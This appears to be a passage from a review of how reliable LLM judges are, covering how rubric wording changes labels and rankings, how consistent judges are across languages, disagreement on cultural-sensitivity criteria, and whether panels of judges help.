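The most common change was from weak commitment to neutral. The models changed their labels for similar shares of the answers that experts had labelled +1 (27.5%), +2 (29.3%) and −1 (27.3%). Chang and colleagues emphasise that the changes were concentrated among the +1 answers, but this is mainly because over half of all answers have that label.

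The different readings of polite phrases may not explain all of this. The pragmatic rubric also contains more examples, and labels from a minimal rubric with one line per label matched those from the balanced rubric only 68% to 81% of the time. A rubric's length and detail may therefore matter as much as its interpretation of polite phrases. Chang and colleagues didn't measure how often a model changes its label when given the same rubric twice.

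Even so, the literal and pragmatic rubrics both give the model the interpretation it should have to infer. Suppose 30 of 100 answers say "we will consider it" and the experts label them all +1. A model that follows the literal rubric gets all 30 right, while the same model following the pragmatic rubric gets all 30 wrong, although its understanding of Japanese is the same. The score then measures how well the model follows instructions and whether those instructions match the answer key. The balanced rubric is a better test of pragmatic inference, though it still includes a warning that the phrase may be a deflection.

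The answer key doesn't settle which reading is correct either. In one example, a company says it will "consider positively" a higher dividend, and the experts labeled this +1, the same score the literal rubric gives. The experts agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but their detailed guidelines included rules for ambiguous cases, which may explain part of the agreement. Peng and colleagues reported that figure for only 94 answers, so the reliability of the larger dataset is uncertain.

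### Which model comes first?

A program that always answered +1 would be right 54.9% of the time. Under the balanced rubric, GPT and Gemini barely beat that figure and Qwen fell just short of it. Claude's lead over the others wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for six comparisons.

Two metrics are even less informative on this dataset. One gives full credit for any answer within one point of the correct label. The published label counts imply that always answering +1 would score 95% on it (Chang and colleagues give 91%). The other is accuracy on the worst category, which can depend on just two strong refusals. The researchers excluded both from their main ranking. They used three methods to combine the results from all rubrics on the remaining three metrics, and each method ranked Claude first, followed by GPT, Gemini and Qwen. When they restored the two weak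 metrics, one method swapped Gemini and Qwen.

The combined ranking doesn't show how much the order of the four models depended on the rubric. Changing only the rubric reversed the order of 47% of the six model pairs on average, close to the 50% expected from two random rankings. Changing the metric reversed 19%, and changing the temperature, which controls randomness, reversed 12%. These figures have no margins of error, and models this close together can easily swap places by chance. Even so, a bank choosing between them would be unwise to rely on a ranking from a single rubric.

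*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in a test of twelve models on Indian financial regulations, changing one clause of the grading instructions moved some models several places in the ranking. The clause told the judge how much rounding to accept.

### Judges that ignore the rubric

Judges can also respond too little to the content of a rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for health advice, so a judge following them should have reversed its verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of replies written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but the researchers checked examples by hand.

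Judges also react to details that shouldn't matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a grading scale but kept the description of each level. Once converted back, the grades differed from the originals by more than the judges' grades ordinarily vary between runs, and every judge was affected to some degree. So publishing a clear rubric, though necessary, doesn't guarantee that the judge applied it.

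### The same answer in another language

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether judges give equivalent answers the same verdict in different languages. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, graded reference answers in 25 languages. The tasks were reading questions, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue. Fu and Liu treated each language version as a separate grader and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two graders. They report an average of about 0.3, although their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

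These figures are low partly because every answer was a reference answer, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them. Kappa is hard to interpret when verdicts are so lopsided. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions, so two language versions would get the same verdict by chance about 0.977² + 0.023² = 95.5% of the time. Its kappa of 0.14 implies actual agreement of 0.955 + 0.14 × 0.045, or about 96%. The last column below applies the same calculation to two other cases.

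| | Answers accepted (%) | Fleiss' kappa | Implied agreement between two languages (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3, reading questions | 79.0 | 0.07 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6 | 0.54 | 79 |

GPT-3.5 had a much lower kappa than GPT-4o but gave more consistent verdicts, so the average kappa is a poor measure of how inconsistent the judges were. Llama, however, was inconsistent by both measures.

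Newer judges do much better on answers that are easy to check. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 matched its own English verdicts 97.8% of the time across 22 other languages on a knowledge test, compared with 85.7% for a Qwen model.

Unlike arithmetic problems, cultural questions may call for different verdicts in different languages. A refusal that sounds considerate in English may sound abrupt in a Japanese translation, and a judge would then be right to change its verdict. Only native speakers of each language can tell such cases from mistakes.

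### When judges disagree about cultural sensitivity

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered yes-or-no questions about one model's replies without reference answers. Some prompts asked for advice or decisions on matters such as credit and hiring, while others concerned violence or crime. The table shows how much the judges agreed on the English replies.

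| | Advice: same verdict (%) | Advice: alpha | Violence: same verdict (%) | Violence: alpha |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8 | 0.40 | 95.5 | 0.90 |
| Is the reply helpful? | 90.1 | 0.19 | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| Does it include warnings? | 82.2 | 0.13 | 80.6 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1 | 0.54 | 77.2 | 0.52 |
| Is it safe? | 73.8 | −0.04 | 92.0 | 0.60 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4 | 0.19 | 53.8 | 0.03 |

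On the violent prompts, the judges' agreement about cultural sensitivity was close to chance in all six languages. Many of the replies were refusals, which gave the judges little cultural content to assess. The criterion was also vague, since judges only had to decide whether the model had considered cultural cues in the prompt. The researchers read some of Gemini's explanations and found that it sometimes checked for any mention of culture and sometimes for stereotypes or discrimination. On the advice prompts, the judges disagreed even more about safety than about cultural sensitivity.

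Raw agreement is misleading here too. The judges agreed on cultural sensitivity more often for advice than for explanations (85.4% against 77.1%), but alpha was much lower for advice (0.19 against 0.54) because one verdict dominated. The study had no human ratings, so it doesn't show which judges were right.

### Prompts that help one judge and hurt another

A prompt that improves one judge may make another worse. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies on four judges with downloadable weights. The judges gave scores from 1 to 5 to texts in 27 languages, and most of the texts were human-written references that deserved high scores.

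Translating the grading instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's scores by 0.83 points on average but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. On Yoruba texts, Aya's scores fell by 2.16. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions for only some languages, so poor translations may partly explain the drop. But the effect also depended on the judge, since the same Yoruba instructions raised Gemma's scores by 0.76.

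Higher scores don't necessarily mean a better judge. Gemma gave unusually low scores with plain English instructions, and other strategies also corrected this. Agreement with human ratings is a better check. For translations involving African languages, translating the English instructions raised Gemma's correlation with human ratings from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22. The study didn't test cultural judgements, but there is little reason to expect prompts to transfer between judges more easily for those.

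More detailed instructions don't reliably help either. When Fu and Liu gave GPT-4o a more specific rubric for reading questions, its consistency across languages fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Asking it to explain its grades improved consistency, but only slightly in most comparisons. In JuICE, definitions and examples helped judges find more errors but also produced more false alarms.

### Which remedies help?

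*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in languages other than English. Of these, 23 compared the judge's grades with human judgments or an answer key in at least one language, but some did so only in English. Eight made neither comparison, including one that relied on GPT-4o alone to grade Nepali. The review recommends checking the judge in every language, keeping people involved, considering other metrics and using several judges. It contains no new experiments, so evidence that these steps work must come from other studies.

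**Validation in each language** has the best support. It shows when to replace a judge or change its prompt, though it doesn't improve the judge itself. For example, Mehrabi and colleagues' human ratings would lead a researcher to translate the instructions for Gemma but not for Aya. A small check can expose a bad judge but can't show which of two good judges is better. For cultural judgements, the human raters also need to come from the right community, since the judges that did well on Luo stories failed on Xichangana ones.

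The idea of using several rubrics follows from Chang and colleagues' results, but the review doesn't recommend it. Using several can reveal that a conclusion depends on a rubric's wording, but none of these studies showed that it makes scores more accurate. Averaging the scores could hide that dependence. If one rubric gives "we will consider it" +1 and another gives it −1, the average is 0, a label that neither rubric supports. It would be better to report the scores separately and ask native speakers which reading fits each case.

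Chance-corrected agreement exposes agreement that could be due to chance, as in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study. But it can also make consistent judges look unreliable, as Fu and Liu's results show. Researchers should report it together with raw agreement and the share of answers in each category.

**Panels of judges** have been tested most directly, with disappointing results. In Fu and Liu's study, a majority vote of three models was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but it was more consistent than the best in only two of ten comparisons. Voting therefore protects against unknowingly choosing a bad judge, but testing the judges first may work better.

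Panels add little when their members make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent judges that a panel is worth from its size, k, and the average correlation between its members' errors, r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different developers may not solve this, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixed panels also made correlated errors. The risk of shared errors is probably greater for cultural content, where judges have sometimes agreed with one another much more than with people.

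Having one judge grade the same item in several languages and combining the grades by vote is no safer. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), voting raised accuracy by about one point on four datasets but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two.
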